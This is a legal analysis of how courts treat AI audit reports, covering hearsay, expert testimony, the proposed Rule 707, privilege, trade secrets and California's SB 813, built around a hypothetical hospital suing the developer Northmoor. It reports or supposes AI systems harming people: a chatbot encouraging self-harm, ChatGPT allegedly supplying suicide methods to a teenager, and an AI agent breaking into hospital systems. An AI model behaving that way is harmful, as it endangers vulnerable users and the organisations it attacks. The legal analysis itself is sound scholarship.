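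The expert therefore has to do some analysis of his own. According to Temple Law School's *When Experts Rely on Experts*, Rule 703 was not meant to let an expert become the "mouthpiece" for someone else's opinions. If he compares Castell's findings with the hospital's server logs and explains how the agent got in, his opinion should be admissible. If he only repeats Castell's statement that Northmoor skipped its tests, it probably won't be. Temple Law School's *Making Sense of F.R.E. 703 (Experts and Inadmissible Evidence)* adds that judges rarely exclude an expert's whole opinion for relying on inadmissible material, but may do so when it rests only on hearsay.

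In *Paddack*, the appeals court sent the case back because the trial judge might not have considered the audits for the limited purpose of explaining the expert's opinion. The trustees got another chance, but they still could not use the reports themselves to prove that the employer owed the money.

The rules are stricter in criminal cases, where defendants have a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court relied on that right to limit how far prosecution experts can present an absent analyst's findings. The right does not apply in civil suits, such as a hospital's suit for damages.

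For most purposes, then, the safest course is to call Castell. She can describe what she saw, explain her methods and answer Northmoor's questions. If she has forgotten the details by the 2033 trial, Rule 803(5) may let the hospital read parts of her report aloud, as long as she once knew the facts herself and wrote them down while they were fresh. This could be the most useful exception for an auditor who wasn't allowed to take notes home. The jurors would hear those passages but normally couldn't take the document into the jury room.

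Castell may not want to testify. She works for neither side, and a judge can protect an outside expert from being forced to give opinions for free, especially about matters the expert never examined. Northmoor and the auditor could address this in the audit contract by agreeing that she will testify and specifying who will pay for her time.

If the auditor might die or move abroad before trial, the hospital should take her deposition early. When a witness is unavailable, a court will generally accept her earlier sworn testimony if the opposing side had the opportunity and a similar motive to question her. Without a deposition, the hospital could try Rule 807, under which courts occasionally admit hearsay that is unusually trustworthy and better than any other evidence the party could reasonably get. A careful report by a dead auditor about a retired model might qualify, but lawyers should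 not rely on this exception.

### Audits performed by AI tools

AI tools already do much of the work in some investigations, including METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. If one of those investigators testified as an expert, Rule 702 would require the side that called her to show that the AI agents' analysis was reliable, which could be difficult because the agents made mistakes.

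The law is less clear when no expert testifies. Suppose Northmoor uses an AI tool to read all 2,140 alerts and offers the printed result, that none concerned the hospital, as evidence. The only witness is the clerk who started the program. According to the National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), a party offering AI output this way usually has to show only that it is relevant and authentic, without a real hearing on whether it is reliable.

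Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. The May 2026 draft would apply the reliability requirements for expert testimony to AI output that is offered without an expert and would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. The party offering the output would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, although in exceptional circumstances other proof, such as convincing validation studies, could be enough. The opponent would also have to receive reasonable notice.

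Rule 707 would cover only some of the AI output in an audit. A transcript in which a chatbot encourages a user to harm himself shows what the chatbot did, so it is not a substitute for expert opinion. But if a second AI model read 10,000 such transcripts and classified 3% of them as dangerous, that classification would be a conclusion an expert might give, and the rule would apply if no qualified witness explained it.

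Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish an earlier version for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule to refer to artificial intelligence, but decided to study it further before publishing it again. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

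The judiciary's AI rules project has since slowed further. *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (Baker Botts, 2026) reported that speakers at an expert panel on October 15 struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026).

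Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would use hearsay law to close the same gap, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). The committee thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, because the rule exists to protect cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. The committee's approach suits audits better, because a judge needs to know how often an AI tool makes mistakes.

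If Rule 707 is ever adopted, a good audit of an AI tool could also help get the tool's output admitted, even if the audit report itself is hearsay. Under the draft note, judges should consider whether evaluators independent of the developer have examined the system.

| Who offers the report | What for | Rule | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic, injured in May 2029 | To show that Northmoor had been warned | 801(c): not hearsay | It needs other proof that the danger was real |
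| The hospital, injured in October 2028 | To prove that Northmoor skipped its tests | 803(6), business records | *Palmer* and *Paddack*; much of the information came from Northmoor's staff |
| The hospital | To prove what managers admitted | 801(d)(2), an opponent's statements | The auditor's written account needs its own route into evidence |
| The hospital | To use the audit as a public finding | 803(8), public records | A private auditor is not a public office |
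| The hospital | To support the auditor's opinions in court | 702 and *Daubert* | No settled audit standards or known error rate |
| The hospital | To support its own expert | 703 | The expert can't just repeat the audit, and the jurors may not see it |
| Northmoor | To prove that it took care | 803(6), or 702 if the auditor testifies | Self-interest; it can't use 801(d)(2) for its own statements |
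| Northmoor | To add context to passages the hospital quotes | 106 | Only the parts that fairness requires |
| Either side | To present an AI tool's analysis without an expert | 401, 403 and 901 now; 707 if adopted | Under 707, it would usually need an expert after all |

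## Can a developer keep an audit report out of court?

An injured person needs a copy of an audit report before she can offer it as evidence. Illinois will make developers publish their reports, but a developer may black out the passages she needs, and many other audits will never become public. Her lawyer can ask for the full report in discovery. The developer may then claim a privilege, which will probably fail for a routine audit. It may also argue that the report would reveal trade secrets, but that argument usually limits who can read the report without keeping it out of the case.

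### Legal advice and preparation for trial

Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). If Northmoor's head of safety emails the company's lawyer to ask whether skipping the cyberattack tests was illegal, Northmoor can withhold the email. She must still answer if the hospital's lawyer asks her under oath whether the company skipped the tests.

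The privilege can also cover a specialist who helps a lawyer understand technical material, much as a translator would. Castell, the auditor, was instead checking Northmoor against a statute and writing a report for the public.

A separate rule protects "work product," meaning documents that a party or its representative prepares because it expects a lawsuit. This protection is weaker, because the other side can get the factual parts if it has a substantial need for them and can't obtain the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. If Northmoor had deleted its logs, for example, the hospital might get test results that Northmoor's lawyers had ordered for the defense.

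A client usually loses attorney–client privilege by showing the lawyer's advice to an outsider, which is one likely reason Anthropic keeps privileged documents from METR. Work product is easier to share without losing protection. In *United States v. Deloitte* (2010), a federal appeals court held that Dow Chemical had not lost this protection by showing work product to its independent auditor, because the auditor was neither Dow's adversary nor likely to pass the material to one. A developer that showed an AI auditor its lawyers' analysis of an incident could try the same argument, but it would be less convincing if the auditor had to publish her findings.

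### Capital One and the Mandiant report

In July 2019 the US bank Capital One discovered that someone had taken personal information about roughly 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020). The bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton on July 20. Four days later, the bank and Debevoise signed a letter hiring the cybersecurity firm Mandiant to investigate under the lawyers' direction and report to them.

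But Mandiant had worked for Capital One since 2015, and a contract from January 2019 already covered the same services. The bank had paid for these in advance and classified the cost as "business critical." When that money ran out, it paid Mandiant from its cybersecurity budget. It reclassified the payments as legal expenses in December, months after customers began to sue.

Mandiant finished its report on September 4. Debevoise gave it to Capital One's legal department and board. It also went to about 50 employees, four federal regulators and the accounting firm Ernst & Young, according to extracts from a magistrate judge's opinion published by the law firm Severson & Werson. The bank did not explain why each of them needed it.

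In *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2020), a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ordered Capital One to give Mandiant's report on the breach to the customers' lawyers, and a district judge upheld the order. To get work-product protection, the bank had to show that litigation was a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote the report, and that Mandiant would not have written essentially the same report without the prospect of litigation. The bank easily met the first condition but failed the second. It had already arranged for Mandiant to investigate this kind of breach, and involving the bank's lawyers changed little except who supervised the work and received the report first.

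The judge treated the wide distribution as evidence that Capital One had needed the report for business and regulatory reasons anyway, not as a waiver of protection. He did not decide whether a jury could see the report. The customers' lawyers received it under a protective order, which restricted how they could use it.

Capital One argued that the order would discourage companies from keeping an investigator on retainer. The judge answered that companies could protect a report by using a different firm, a different team or a different scope of work. Sullivan & Cromwell point out, however, that a firm that already knows the company's systems can often respond better.

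A California federal court had protected an earlier Mandiant report, about a breach at the credit bureau Experian, partly because Experian's incident-response team never received the full version. This suggests that the team didn't need the report for its work. But the rule also gives companies a reason to withhold findings from the engineers who could fix the problem.

In a more recent case, FirstEnergy, an Ohio-based electricity company, began two internal investigations after federal prosecutors brought charges in a bribery case, according to Heller, Ongun and colleagues (2025) in *Court Upholds Privilege in Internal Investigations*. Shareholders sued for fraud and asked for documents from the investigations. A district court ordered FirstEnergy to produce them, but the Sixth Circuit reversed that order in October 2025. "There is no such thing as legal advice without facts," the court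 wrote, according to Mondaq's *Sixth Circuit Reaffirms Privilege Protections During Internal Investigations*. As Wachtell Lipton (2025) summarize the decision, courts will protect an investigation that lawyers direct for a clear legal purpose, even if the company also uses the results to make business decisions.

The two decisions are compatible because FirstEnergy needed lawyers to work out what had happened and what liability it faced, while Capital One had already ordered its investigation as a routine service.

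### Audits that a statute requires

An audit under the Illinois law is a weaker candidate for protection than the Mandiant report. The developer must get one every year, so the same report would exist even if no one threatened to sue. Hiring the auditor through a law firm wouldn't change that. Permission to redact the copy on a website doesn't create a privilege, and the exemption from public-records requests applies to copies that the state holds, not to discovery from the developer.

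The same reasoning should apply to the audits that six companies promised the White House. The companies announced these audits as a way to check their controls, so they would struggle to argue later that the purpose was to prepare for litigation.

A developer can still protect a separate investigation after an accident. The table shows how this might work if the hospital sued Northmoor in federal court.

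| Document | Could Northmoor withhold it? |
|---|---|
| The release log and alert records | No |
| Castell's unredacted report | Probably not, but the judge could restrict who reads it |
| An email asking Northmoor's lawyer whether skipping the tests was illegal | Yes |
| The lawyer's comments on Castell's draft, which he sent to her | Probably not, unless he wrote them because he expected a lawsuit |
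| A report from investigators whom the lawyers hired after the hospital complained | Probably, but not the facts in it |

The result could differ in state court. Illinois courts protect fewer communications with a company's lawyers, generally only those of senior decision-makers and the advisers they rely on. An ordinary engineer's email to the lawyer might not be protected. Illinois also gives work-product protection mainly to lawyers' theories and plans, so the investigators' factual findings would be easier to get.

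Lawyer-led investigations are useful because a company needs a private way to find out whether it broke the law. But a developer may put its frank analysis in the lawyers' report and give the auditor a much blander account. An auditor should ask whether such a report exists, even if she can't read it, and interview the people who know the facts.

### A privilege for self-criticism

Some developers will ask courts to recognize a privilege for honest self-examination. The idea comes from *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a malpractice case in which a federal judge protected the minutes of hospital staff meetings about patient care. He thought doctors would stop criticizing each other if patients' lawyers could read what they said.

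Courts still disagree about whether a "self-critical analysis" privilege lets companies withhold their own safety reviews. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman wanted the minutes of his ship's safety committee. The Ninth Circuit refused to protect routine safety reviews carried out before an accident, reasoning that companies have good reasons to do them even without a privilege, including avoiding lawsuits. California judges can't create new privileges, and a state appeals court rejected this one in 1996. Legislatures can, and several states have created privileges for companies' voluntary environmental audits.

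Even courts that accept the privilege normally require the company to have expected confidentiality, which rules out most of a report written for publication. A developer would have its strongest claim with an internal incident review in which employees were told they could speak freely, but many courts would reject even that.

### Trade secrets

An audit report might reveal how a developer trains its models, or how someone could defeat its safeguards. Federal courts recognize no absolute privilege for trade secrets like these, but under Rule 26(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can order a party to reveal them "only in a specified way." The judge might let only the hospital's lawyers and outside experts read Castell's full report, and only on a computer at Northmoor's office. The judge might also seal any pages containing the secrets if the lawyers file them with the court.

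This is usually a sensible compromise, but the lawyers may be unable to show the report to their own client or warn other hospitals. If the case settles, the public may never learn what was in the report.

Controlled access can also go wrong. In the *New York Times* copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI let the newspapers' lawyers search its training data on two virtual machines it provided. After more than 150 hours of work, the search results on one machine were lost, according to Cen and colleagues. The *Times* alleged that OpenAI's engineers had deleted them, while OpenAI blamed improper handling of the machines. OpenAI later agreed to do more of the searching itself.

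### The privatization of proof

Cen and colleagues argue that disputes like this are part of a larger shift in authority from courts to the private companies that hold the evidence, which they call the "privatization of proof." They identify seven kinds of access that AI developers usually have and their opponents lack:

- the model itself
- the data used to train and test it
- documentation of design decisions
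- logs of how the system behaved in use
- expertise
- computing power
- infrastructure, meaning the tools for running and analyzing the model

Courts tend to focus on the first four. But a plaintiff who wins a copy of a model may still be unable to afford the computers to test it, or to find an expert who can. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) adds that many of the best independent testers used to work for frontier developers and may still own shares in them. Their organizations also need the developers' cooperation, so these testers may not want to testify for a plaintiff.

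A plaintiff must show why she needs a document before the judge will order the developer to produce it, but she may be unable to show that without seeing the document. A published audit report can give her the details she needs to justify a specific request. The hospital, for example, could ask for the September 12 release checklist and the records of four late alerts, instead of asking for everything about safety and being told that the request is too broad.

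A developer might also resist further disclosure by arguing that the audit report already contains everything the plaintiff needs. The California court in the TrueAllele case accepted a similar argument about published descriptions of the DNA software. The defendant in the New Jersey case answered this argument well by pointing to FST, a different DNA program whose source code turned out to discard some of the data, a choice that nobody could have discovered from its documentation. An audit report is also a summary, and the auditor may not have examined the part of the system that injured the plaintiff.

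Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for deciding how much access a plaintiff should get. The judge first compares what each side has, and denies the request if the plaintiff can already prove her claim or couldn't prove it even with everything the developer has.

The judge then compares benefits and risks. The benefit is what the plaintiff would have to spend to recreate the access she wants. The risk is the developer's expected loss from granting it. The judge does the same calculation for the minimum access that would let the plaintiff reproduce the wrong she alleges. The request passes if

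requested benefit ÷ requested risk ≥ minimum benefit ÷ minimum risk.

Finally, the developer can propose a safer alternative, such as supervised testing, as long as it is equally useful for proving the claim and doesn't lower the ratio. It could even let the jury assume that the missing evidence is unfavorable.

Suppose the hospital wants a copy of Tern 4.2's weights, which would cost $500 million to recreate. The minimum it needs is supervised testing at Northmoor's office, which would cost $2 million to recreate and expose Northmoor to an expected loss of $100,000, a ratio of 20. A leak of the weights would cost Northmoor $2 billion. If the chance of a leak is 5%, the expected loss is $100 million and the ratio is 5, so the request fails. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is $20 million and the ratio is 25, so the request passes.

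The answer therefore depends on a probability that nobody can measure well and the developer has reason to exaggerate. The formula also doesn't work for old records, because no amount of money would recreate evidence such as Northmoor's alert records for October 10, 2028, which may be the hospital's most important evidence. The first and last steps are more useful, because they require both sides to explain what the plaintiff needs to prove and whether something less sensitive would be enough.

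### Would developers look less hard?

Developers may investigate less or write less down if plaintiffs can use audit reports, but legally shielding the reports would deprive courts of what may be the best record of what a developer knew.

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, takes seriously the danger that a developer that investigates a risk may create evidence that its model causes harm and proof that it knew. Proof of knowledge can lead to punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish the defendant. Makers of other dangerous products have the same incentive not to investigate, but regulators often require them to test and report. AI developers have faced much less regulatory pressure to do so, although they have most of the expertise needed to discover the risks.

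Making developers pay for harm regardless of fault would not remove the problem. Evidence of what a developer knew would still affect punitive damages, and the developer would have even more reason to avoid evidence that its model caused an injury. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer choosing whether to let people download a model or use it only through the developer's servers. The servers keep logs that could show who used the model for a cyberattack. Releasing the model for download is riskier, but it makes the developer's role harder to prove.

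His argument relies mainly on economic reasoning and experience with products such as toxic chemicals. He doesn't show how much testing AI developers have avoided for fear of lawsuits, and he acknowledges that self-interest is not developers' only motive.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, reply that good records can reduce a responsible developer's liability. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough records of risk management could reduce an operator's liability and make insurance easier to get. AI developers already use their testing as a defense. In its answer to the Raine family's suit, OpenAI said that GPT-4o had passed thorough testing, including on users' mental health.

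Both sides are partly right. Test records hurt a developer most in court when it ignored what it found. Liability therefore discourages testing most at companies that don't expect to fix their flaws, which are also the ones that most need an outside auditor.

Ramakrishnan suggests several laws that would change this calculation. One would impose extra damages on a developer that injures someone without having hired competent, independent outsiders to look for that kind of risk. Suppose a developer without an audit has a 10% chance of having to pay $100 million, an expected cost of $10 million. An audit would cost $1 million and, by creating a damaging record, raise the chance of paying to 15%. The expected cost with an audit would be $16 million, so a selfish developer would skip it. If the law doubled damages for developers without an audit, the expected cost of skipping it would be $20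 million, making the audit cheaper. This example ignores any injuries the audit might prevent, and preventing them would make the audit more attractive.

Another proposal would make a company's officers and directors personally liable if it caused a catastrophe without having hired such outsiders. But Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability would be enough. A developer already facing bankruptcy has little more to lose, so it might even take greater risks to try to avoid it. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate risks and empower independent experts or officials to check that they do.

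Mandatory audits are the best reply to the argument about incentives, because a developer can't avoid a damaging report by deciding not to order one. But employees can still leave awkward facts out of emails, and managers can make vaguer promises in the safety framework so that the auditor has less to check. Rules about records would help. California will make auditors keep their supporting documents for ten years, and Illinois should do the same. Legislators could also require developers to record specific events, such as every decision to skip a test and the name of the manager who approved it.

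### Two compromises from other fields

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents in the United States. Federal law bars people from using any part of the Board's report in a suit for damages over the accident. The Board's regulations apply this ban to the report containing its conclusions, such as the probable cause of a crash. Lawyers can use the investigators' separate factual reports, and the investigators can testify about facts but not give opinions. Manufacturers lend the NTSB technical staff, but the Board doesn't let lawyers or insurers take part in the investigation. These rules keep the Board out of arguments about blame while letting injured people use most of what it found.

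Under a similar rule for AI audits, the hospital could tell the jury when Northmoor released Tern 4.2 and when it ran the tests. The hospital could not use Castell's judgment that the delay was a "material deviation," and Northmoor could not use the words "substantially complied." Neither side would lose much, because those labels are vague. The hospital could still hire an expert to explain why the tests mattered.

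The line between facts and conclusions is harder to draw for AI, because even a safeguard's failure rate depends on how the auditor scored the tests. Auditors would need to put their raw results and scoring rules in a separate factual section, or lawyers would dispute which statements in the report are factual. The NTSB is also a government agency that investigates after an accident. A private auditor paid by the developer has a weaker claim to special treatment. A court may also need the auditor's opinion on whether the developer's precautions were adequate.

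The other model comes from financial auditing. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Documents that a firm prepares specifically for an inspection are privileged, so plaintiffs can't get them in discovery. They can still seek the firm's original audit papers, which existed before the inspection. The PCAOB publishes part of each inspection report, but it keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

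Copying this protection for AI audit reports would be a mistake. The PCAOB inspects auditors, not the companies they audit, so its closest equivalent would be a regulator that re-checks AI auditors' work. If California sent a second team to re-check Castell's audit, the team's notes and her answers to its questions could be privileged, while her report and original evidence remained available to the hospital. She might then admit a mistake more readily. If the hospital also wanted to sue her, it would lose some evidence against her, but it would keep its evidence against Northmoor.

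Twelve months of secrecy would be too long, though. A developer can release several models in a year, and the same auditor might approve all of them using the method the regulator had criticized. The regulator could give the auditor 60 days to fix the problem and immediately warn any developer whose current audit depended on that method.

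## How much weight should a report carry?

When a judge admits an audit report, the jurors normally decide how much it should count. Legislators can leave that decision to the jurors, with the audit as one piece of evidence among many. Or they can make part of it themselves, for example by writing a law under which a certified developer almost can't lose. California's legislators moved from one end of this range to the other while drafting SB 813, the state's law on independent verification organizations (IVOs).

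### Four legal effects

Suppose a family sues a chatbot developer because their son injured himself during an all-night conversation with its chatbot. The developer had passed an audit. After hearing all the evidence, the jurors think it 60% likely that the developer was careless and that its carelessness caused the injury. In an ordinary negligence case the family would win, because its claim is more likely than not to be true.

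If the law treats the audit only as evidence, the family still wins. The jurors had already taken the audit into account when they arrived at 60%, and the developer needed it to bring them down to 50% or less.

Under a rebuttable presumption of care, the judge must treat the developer as careful until the family produces enough evidence that it wasn't. The family in this example has that evidence, so in the weakest version of the rule, the presumption disappears and the jurors decide as usual. A legislature could instead require "clear and convincing" evidence of carelessness, and a 60% probability of carelessness would not meet that standard.

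An affirmative defense lets a defendant win even if the plaintiff proves her whole case. The defendant has to raise it and prove that its conditions are met. If the only condition is a valid certificate, a developer that produces one wins, whatever the jurors think of its conduct.

Immunity leads to the same result, often sooner. A judge may dismiss the suit before discovery, so the family might never see the developer's internal records.

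| Effect of the audit | What the developer must prove | What the family must prove | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence | Nothing, but it can use the audit to raise doubts | Carelessness and causation, more likely than not | The family wins |
| Rebuttable presumption of care | That it held a valid certificate | Enough carelessness to end the presumption, then the same as above | The family wins, unless the law demands stronger proof |
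| Affirmative defense | That it held a valid certificate | An exception, such as intentional misconduct | The developer wins |
| Immunity | That the law covers it | An exception, if there is one | The developer wins, perhaps before discovery |

### The tugboats without radios

Unless a statute changes the rule, American courts treat compliance with a standard only as evidence. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two coal barges sank in a storm while tugs were towing them up the Atlantic coast. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews had missed the weather reports. Only some tugs carried radios at the time, and the tugs' owners argued that they had followed industry custom.

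Judge Learned Hand found the owners negligent anyway. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available ..." A court can look to custom to learn which precautions are practical, but it decides for itself which ones are necessary. A developer could therefore follow every practice common among its competitors, pass an audit that checked those practices, and still lose because a jury thought the whole industry was too lax.

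Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported decisions and found that complying with a standard is almost never conclusive and that breaking one is rarely enough by itself. Their main finding is ordinary textbook law, but they disclose that they researched and drafted the article with ChatGPT's help, which is a reason to check its individual citations.

*Benavides v. Tesla*, a suit over a fatal crash, shows that citing a standard may not protect a company from liability. Tesla wanted to cite an engineering classification under which its driver-assistance system needed a driver's constant supervision. The plaintiffs asked the judge to exclude the classification as unfairly prejudicial, but she let Tesla use it. In August 2025 the jury ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million.

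Hurwitz and Lu also explain why a new AI standard deserves less weight than an old industrial one. Custom is valuable mainly because it records what people have learned from experience. A standard for ladders reflects decades of falls, but the writers of the first standards for AI agents will have to guess at many of the accidents that could happen.

Medicine is the main exception to Hand's rule. Courts usually judge a doctor by what competent members of the profession ordinarily do, and AI developers might ask for the same treatment because jurors can't evaluate their engineering. But courts mostly apply this professional standard to professions that license and can discipline their members, and software engineers generally don't need a license.

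Violating a statute usually hurts a defendant's case more than complying with one helps it. If a driver breaks a law requiring headlights at night and hits someone, then under a doctrine called negligence per se, the violation may be enough to prove he was careless. But a driver who has his headlights on can still be careless, for example by speeding in fog.

The doctrine applies only if legislators meant the statute to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm the plaintiff suffered. If an Illinois audit found that a chatbot developer broke its safety framework, the family in the example could not easily rely on that violation, because the Illinois Act is aimed at catastrophes.

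### How SB 813 lost its shield

The March 2025 version of SB 813 would have had California's attorney general designate private bodies, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify AI models and applications. In a lawsuit over injury or property damage, the defendant would have had an affirmative defense if the product was certified when the injury happened. The only exception was for intentional misconduct.

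According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the bill's defense for certified products amounted to "near total immunity." It would have protected companies that used a certified product as well as the product's developer. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the vehicles on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not recover damages from the company or the developer. The certifier might lose its designation, but the bill provided no other penalty.

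The committee was right to treat the defense as a form of immunity, because a defendant would not have needed to show that either it or the certifier had been careful.

Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, then agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had exercised reasonable care. Unlike the defense, the presumption did not cover other companies. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a plaintiff could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it.

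This change removed nearly all of the protection. A plaintiff who claims negligence already has to produce evidence of carelessness, and that evidence would normally have ended the presumption. The presumption might still have mattered when the accident itself was the only evidence, as when a self-driving car accelerates into a wall for no apparent reason. It would also have let the developer's lawyers say during settlement talks that the law presumed their client careful. But it would have been useless against a strict liability claim, in which the plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness.

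By January 2026 the presumption was gone too, and a Senate floor analysis listed no provision about lawsuits. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that the bill now lacked "clear incentives" for companies. A clause about lawsuits returned in July, when McNerney accepted an amendment in the Assembly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) contains the first draft of that clause. Legislators changed the wording again before the governor signed the bill in September.

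### What section 8898.4(b) leaves open

The final clause, in the text on GovBuddy, covers any legal action alleging that a defendant caused harm by developing, modifying or using an AI system or model. If someone carried out an audit that followed a standard "identified under this chapter," that fact is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action."

The clause makes the existence of an audit relevant, whatever the auditor concluded. An auditor can follow a standard perfectly and still find that the product is dangerous, so the clause, read literally, would help a developer that failed its audit as much as one that passed. A sensible judge would not let a lawyer tell the jury about the audit and hide the result. But the clause does not itself make the audit's findings admissible, so they would still have to satisfy the hearsay rules.

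The clause also leaves unclear which audits count. The July draft referred to an audit "on the system or model," but the final version omits that phrase, so a developer might try to rely on an audit of a different product or of its general procedures. The clause also doesn't require that an IVO did the audit or that the audit came before the injury. The 2025 versions did require a certificate that was valid when the plaintiff was hurt. Judges can fill most of these gaps by asking whether a particular audit makes any disputed fact more or less likely, as they would for other evidence.

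It is also unclear what counts as an "identified" standard. The July draft required a standard published by the proposed state commission, but legislators dropped the commission from the bill in August. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, complained that the bill did not specify who would identify a standard or how. Under the final law, California's Government Operations Agency must "identify and consider" existing standards when it writes the criteria for IVOs. A developer could argue that every standard the agency considered has been identified, and a plaintiff would answer that considering a standard is different from approving it.

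Under the clause, a developer can offer the audit as a sign of care, and a plaintiff can use it to show when the developer learned about a flaw. The Business Software Alliance was more worried about companies with no audit, because a plaintiff might argue that a careful company would have paid for one. It asked legislators to state that the absence of an audit could not by itself establish fault. The final law provides only that SB 813 doesn't create liability solely for failing to follow a standard.

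The group predicted that companies would buy audits defensively, which would make a voluntary system less voluntary. It may be right, though more audits would not necessarily be bad. But a company that buys an audit mainly for its lawyers may ask the auditor narrow questions.

According to the law-firm summary on Mondaq, the clause's exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. That is possible, although the clause doesn't mention mitigation. The clause mostly restates the common law in negligence cases. It could matter more in product-defect cases, where some courts resist evidence about how careful the manufacturer was, because it covers any action alleging harm. The words "not conclusive" should prevent a judge from ending a case just because the defendant had an audit.

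### The argument for a stronger shield

Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, argued that the bill would lower legal risk and improve incentives for business. A group of academics and civil society experts who supported the original version thought legal clarity would help people trust and adopt AI.

A stronger reason for protection is that audits create records that plaintiffs can use. If developers get nothing in return, a voluntary system may attract mainly those that need auditing least. Jurors also judge with hindsight, which can make almost any missing precaution look obvious after a death. A developer that paid for a thorough audit and fixed every problem the auditor found might still lose in court. A predictable rule would make that risk easier to insure.

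Ohio has used this approach for data breaches since 2018. A business sued by customers over a breach has an affirmative defense if its security program reasonably conformed to a recognized framework, such as one from NIST, the US standards agency. The business must prove that it conformed, whereas the first version of SB 813 required only a certificate.

The main argument against making an audit a complete defense is that it would weaken the developer's incentive to fix flaws. Suppose a certified chatbot has a flaw with a 5% chance of causing $200 million in harm, and a repair would cost $4 million. If the developer expects to pay for the harm, its expected cost is $10 million, so it makes the repair. If the audit is only evidence and reduces the chance of losing in court by a third, the expected cost is still about $6.7 million, and the developer still makes the repair. If the audit is a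 complete defense, the expected legal cost is zero, and the developer saves money by leaving the flaw alone, unless the certifier objects or the developer fears for its reputation.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee added that companies using a certified product would have a reason not to look for dangers, since they would lose the defense only for intentional misconduct, and that certifiers would compete for clients by lowering their standards. Experience in Gujarat supports the second concern, because readers could learn almost nothing from a pass issued by an auditor whom the factory had chosen and paid.

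Other opponents pointed out that the shield could protect a developer even after the attorney general had begun to remove the certifier's designation. Their example was a certified AI drone that accidentally brings down a passenger plane.

The most persuasive objection came from the Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs and so have an interest of their own. They noted that a court can already give a company credit for following good standards when deciding whether it met its duty of care. A shield therefore helps a developer most when the standards were poor, or when a jury would otherwise have found the developer careless.

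Fathom had an interest too, since it told the committee that it was one of the few organizations qualified to become a certifier. It cited accounting standards and LEED, a rating system for environmentally friendly buildings, as successful models, but neither protects those who comply from all liability. A tenant can still sue over a collapsed balcony in a LEED-rated building. In *United States v. Simon* (1969), a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of accountants even though expert witnesses had testified that they followed accepted standards. The court considered compliance persuasive but not conclusive, and California chose almost the same wording for AI 57 years later.

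Two business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed the 2025 bill that offered the shield, partly because the bill excluded industry from the certifying bodies.

California's final rule is better as long as auditors lack agreed standards and developers choose their own auditors. If legislators later want to reward audits more generously, they could protect an audited developer from punitive damages unless it ignored the auditor's findings, and victims would still receive full compensation. Legislators could also have courts presume that an audited developer took reasonable care, but only if the developer proves that an outside body chose the auditor, that the auditor checked the version the plaintiff used for the hazard that injured her, and that the developer fixed the flaws the auditor found.

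### When a clean report proves little

Even an excellent audit deserves no weight on a question the auditor didn't examine. Suppose that before seeing the audit, a juror thinks there is a 50% chance that a chatbot's self-harm safeguards were inadequate. Suppose also that a chatbot with adequate safeguards always passes. If the audit would catch inadequate safeguards 90% of the time, a pass should lower the juror's estimate to about 9%. If it would catch them 20% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 44%. If the auditor never tested how the chatbot responds to users who may harm themselves, the estimate should stay at 50%.

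This is a serious limitation because the Illinois audits will cover catastrophic risks, while many current lawsuits are about other harms. For example, Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT gave their teenage son information about suicide methods that he used, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

Even if OpenAI had already passed an Illinois audit, the report would not have shown how ChatGPT responded to a suicidal teenager. Its findings on internal controls could have been evidence of how the company made decisions, but they would have done little to establish whether ChatGPT was defective or caused this death.

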